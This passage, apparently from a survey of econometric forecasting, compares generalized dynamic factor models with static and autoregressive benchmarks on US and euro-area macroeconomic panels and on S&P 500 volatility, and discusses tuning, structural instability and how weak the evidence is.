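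A survey index of this kind usually stays close to last month's value, so a forecast that ignores the idiosyncratic component ξ will miss by a lot. It is more surprising that FHLR failed even with a forecast of ξ. Di Bonaventura and colleagues predict ξ from past values of the observed series x rather than of the estimated ξ, which may explain the failure.

An invented example shows how costly this can be. Suppose χ and ξ each have variance 1/2 and follow autoregressions with coefficient 0.95. If we know both components, the best forecast is 0.95χₜ + 0.95ξₜ, which equals 0.95xₜ, and its error variance is 0.0975. The best forecast of ξ from x alone is 0.475xₜ, since x does not reveal which half of a movement is idiosyncratic. Adding this to the forecast of χ gives

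0.95χₜ + 0.475(χₜ + ξₜ) = 1.425χₜ + 0.475ξₜ,

which counts part of χ twice and gives ξ only half the weight it should have. The error variance is 0.323, or 3.3 times that of the autoregression. Fitting an autoregression to x − χ̂ avoids the problem when the estimate of χ is good. The poor results for the survey index are therefore better evidence against this way of combining the components than against generalized principal components. They also support the practical advice of Boivin and Ng, because a direct regression on the factors and the target's past finds the right weights by itself.

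Di Bonaventura and colleagues also repeated the exercise with parts of the panel removed. Without the 21 price series, FHLR's relative MSFE for industrial production fell from 0.90 to 0.80 when they chose r by Bai and Ng's criterion. For unemployment, the simplest static forecast's relative MSFE fell from 0.84 to 0.76 when they used Onatski's method. They tried 180 combinations of model, data set and selection method for each target, so the best results will look good partly by luck. But the result for prices is more than luck, because dropping them did not increase the error for either target in any of the 15 combinations of model and selection method.

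This is evidence against the idea that a larger panel is always better. A group of closely related series can produce a factor of its own that counts as one of the r factors but contains little information about the target. Boivin and Ng made this argument in a separate 2006 paper. The eigenvalue conditions guarantee only that adding series helps in the limit, so adding another twenty to a particular panel may not help.

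### The euro area

Della Marra (2017), in *A forecasting performance comparison of dynamic factor models*, applied a design like Giovannelli's to 176 monthly series for the euro area. Della Marra chose the settings using data from 1986 to 2000, then tested forecasts from January 2001 to November 2015 against an autoregression of order four. The forecasts were for 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The table averages the 6-, 12- and 24-month results to make them comparable with the US ones.

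| Target and test period | FHLZ | FHLR | Static method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, to April 2008 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Inflation, to April 2008 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Industrial production, to November 2015 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Inflation, to November 2015 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.23 |

For industrial production before the crisis, the European values for FHLZ and FHLR are within 0.01 of the US values, and the three methods rank in the same order. This is the best evidence that FHLZ's advantage in calm periods is real, although the European test has only 88 months before the crisis. Over the whole period, the three methods tie.

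The methods did less well at shorter horizons. In one-month-ahead forecasts of industrial production before the crisis, all three had errors 15% to 24% larger than the autoregression's. When the later years are included, their errors were 3% to 8% smaller than the autoregression's.

The factor methods did better relative to the autoregression when the evaluation period included the 2008 recession and later years, because the autoregression did very badly during and after the recession. For industrial production six months ahead, FHLZ's relative MSFE fell from 0.92 to 0.66, so its MSFE was about a third lower than the autoregression's. However, a formal test did not reject equal accuracy for industrial production at any horizon over the whole period. If most of the gain comes from a few months around one recession, the sample contains little independent evidence that FHLZ is more accurate.

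The static method's inflation figures call for some caution. Della Marra's calibration selected a twelve-year window and nine lags of inflation for this forecast. For the final test, she shortened the window to seven years to match the other two methods but kept the nine lags. That left the 24-month regression with roughly fifty observations for more than a dozen coefficients, which probably explains much of its relative MSFE of 1.47.

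Giovannelli and his co-authors tested the methods on 176 euro-area series from 1985 to 2016. Before the crisis, the three factor methods ranked as they did in the United States, but all three did badly against the autoregression in forecasting inflation. Over the full period, FHLR was the best by a small margin for both targets. But Della Marra, using what was probably a very similar data set, found that FHLZ was the best for inflation.

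In the US panel, FHLR was most accurate for real variables and FHLZ for nominal ones, but Della Marra found FHLZ most accurate for real variables and no method clearly best for nominal ones. FHLZ's errors for wages were 36% to 57% larger than the autoregression's in Della Marra's study, whereas in the US panel they were about the same size. The US results are therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a method by type of variable.

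### Why the studies disagree

The forecasts differ in too many ways for one cause to explain all the disagreements, but tuning is an important one. The static method has one main setting, the number of factors (r), while FHLR has at least three. Changing r from six to five lowered the static method's pre-crisis average for US industrial production from 1.19 to 1.10, a larger change than the difference between FHLZ and FHLR. The first-release results were also sensitive to the choice of r.

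The chosen settings also vary a lot between studies. For euro-area inflation, Della Marra's calibration of FHLR gave one static factor and three common shocks, which the usual static model rules out. Giovannelli's gave five static factors for US inflation. When the results differ this much, calibration is partly fitting chance features of the sample it uses.

The test period matters at least as much. Boivin and Ng's data end in 1998 and Schumacher's in 2004, so neither study covers the recession that reversed Giovannelli's ranking for industrial production. The period also affects the benchmark autoregression. Inflation was stable and hard to predict for much of the Great Moderation, and a factor method can have a relative MSFE below 1 simply because the autoregression was fitted to more turbulent years.

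Another possible cause is that researchers tend to know their own method best. Forni and Lippi helped develop both FHLR and FHLZ, and Forni also co-wrote the first-release study. Serena Ng co-developed the standard criterion for the number of static factors. But the evidence does not suggest a strong bias. Giovannelli's comparison gave the static method the benefit of hindsight and reported FHLZ's poor results during the crisis. The first-release study reported that FHLR failed for the purchasing managers' index. Schumacher and den Reijer, who did not develop FHLR, still found it better.

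More generally, the differences in accuracy between methods are small for the amount of evidence available. Forecasts 24 months ahead overlap heavily, so 30 years of monthly tests contain only about 15 separate two-year periods. This makes a difference of 5% or 10% hard to distinguish from chance.

### Instability

All the factor methods assume that covariances stay constant, at least within the estimation window, but covariances changed during the recession of 2008 and 2009. Giovannelli and his co-authors plot the sum of squares of all 115 standardized series over time, and it rises much faster in the recession than before. Factor models are more vulnerable to such changes than autoregressions because their forecasts depend on the relationships between the series as well as on the target's own behavior.

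They use this difference to explain their results. For inflation, the target changed little but the panel changed a lot, so the factor methods became less accurate relative to the autoregression. For industrial production, the target changed, which hurt the autoregression more than it hurt FHLR and the static method. They think FHLZ did worst because it depends more on stationarity than the other two. In the 2016 Giovannelli working paper, they attributed the reversal for industrial production entirely to the crisis.

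A test by Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi that compares accuracy over a moving window of 61 months supports the timing. Around the crisis, FHLR and the static method forecast industrial production significantly better than FHLZ and the autoregression did, and the autoregression was significantly better than FHLZ. Most of the differences then moved back towards their earlier levels.

The explanation for FHLZ is plausible but less well supported. FHLZ estimates an autoregression for every block of series and then extrapolates it for up to 24 months, so a change in the dynamics can affect every step. But in the euro area, FHLZ forecast better than the autoregression during the same crisis, and it tied with the other two methods over the full test. One recession in each of two economies is not enough evidence to show that the method is fragile.

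The instability objection is still serious for anyone who wants forecasts mainly for recessions. A rolling window is the simplest defence, but it adapts slowly. Six months after a break, only 5% of a 120-month window comes from the new regime, and the old data take ten years to drop out completely. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves fewer observations for the spectral density matrix, which is already hard to estimate.

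A more ambitious response is to let the model's parameters vary over time. Marco Del Negro and Christopher Otrok (2008) and Jakob Mikkelsen and two co-authors (2015) developed such models, and several other researchers have proposed ways to detect breaks or to estimate factors despite them. If a series' loading drifts from 1 to 0.5 over ten years, a fixed loading would be estimated near the average of 0.75, while a time-varying one could follow the decline. But letting the loading vary adds estimation error in every month, including those in which nothing changes. As of 2018, Giovannelli and his co-authors knew of no study that had used such models in a realistic forecasting test. It is also doubtful that these models would have done better in 2008, since no method can estimate a new loading before the data reflect it.

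### Other methods for large panels

The same US comparison included three other methods. The three-pass regression filter of Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt is designed to keep only the factors relevant to the target. A method by Catherine Doz, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin estimates the factors by maximum likelihood instead of principal components. Bayesian regression, proposed by Christine De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin, uses no factors. It puts all the series into one equation and shrinks their coefficients towards zero to limit estimation error. The table repeats the FHLZ and FHLR averages for comparison.

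| Method | Industrial production, to 2007 | Industrial production, to 2014 | Inflation, to 2007 | Inflation, to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHLZ | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| FHLR | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Three-pass filter | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Bayesian regression | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

For inflation, the three-pass filter nearly matched FHLZ before the crisis. Bayesian regression was slightly better over the full period, mainly because of a relative MSFE of 0.90 at 24 months. None of the three beat the autoregression for industrial production over the full period. For the three-pass filter and maximum likelihood, Giovannelli and his co-authors report results from the settings that did best in the test itself, so these figures are, if anything, too favourable.

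Peña and Yohai choose weights that minimize forecast errors. This takes Boivin and Ng's argument further, because it drops the factor model entirely rather than only leaving its dynamics unrestricted. One-sided dynamic principal components, a related idea, summarize the panel by weighted sums of present and past values, so unlike Brillinger's components they need no future observations.

### Stock volatility

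Ammon and Heinz (2026), in *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection*, forecast the monthly volatility of S&P 500 stocks one month ahead, from January 1990 to February 2025. They ran a generalized dynamic factor model in its FHLZ form, with 100 random orderings and a bandwidth of 10. Each window had 120 months and an average of 445 stocks, so n was almost four times T. The Hallin and Liška criterion selected one common shock in most windows and two in the rest, while the number of static factors varied between two and six.

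The generalized dynamic factor model's main competitor was a pooled model, which fits one short autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) equation, with the same coefficients, to every stock. Apart from the shared coefficients, the pooled model uses no information from other stocks. Ammon and Heinz show that it is a restricted dynamic factor model. Stocks can differ in how strongly they react to a common shock, but the effect has to fade at the same rate for all of them. The generalized model exists largely to relax that restriction.

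Forecast errors were measured on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were also used each month to build the portfolio with the lowest expected volatility, and its actual volatility was then recorded. All five methods in the table used the same forecast of the correlations between stocks.

| Volatility forecast | Mean squared log error | Annual portfolio volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized dynamic factor model | 0.495 | 9.87% |
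| Static factor model | 0.501 | 10.09% |
| Separate ARMA for each stock | 0.502 | 9.78% |
| ARMA pooled within five industries | 0.495 | 9.27% |
| ARMA pooled across all stocks | 0.496 | 9.13% |

The generalized model ties for first place on squared error, but it is only 1.4% better than a separate equation for each stock. The methods differ more clearly in the portfolio results, where the fully pooled model is significantly better than all the others. The ranking differs because the portfolio weights depend only on how volatile each stock is forecast to be relative to the others. Doubling every forecast would leave the weights unchanged.

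Ammon and Heinz split the squared error into an error in the common level and an error in the differences between stocks. The generalized model's error was 0.157 in the level and 0.338 in the differences, and the fully pooled model's was 0.161 and 0.335. The pooled model was slightly better at forecasting the differences, the part that matters for the portfolio. A gap of 0.003 seems too small to explain a difference of 0.74 percentage points in volatility, so the size of individual mistakes, or which stocks they affect, probably matters too.

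Stocks may still respond to shocks at different rates, even though the pooled model forecast better by assuming the same rate for all of them. With 120 observations, the errors from estimating hundreds of separate responses can be larger than the error from that assumption. Extending the window to 180 months left the gap between the two models about the same, at 0.80 percentage points, so the generalized model would need much more data than that to match the pooled model, if it can.

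The generalized factor model produced a less volatile portfolio than the static one in five of seven subperiods. The static model did better in 2005–2009 and in 2020 to early 2025, which include the financial crisis and the pandemic. Its advantage was less than 0.1 percentage points in both, but the pattern resembles the one for US industrial production, where FHLZ was also ahead in calm years and behind in the crisis.
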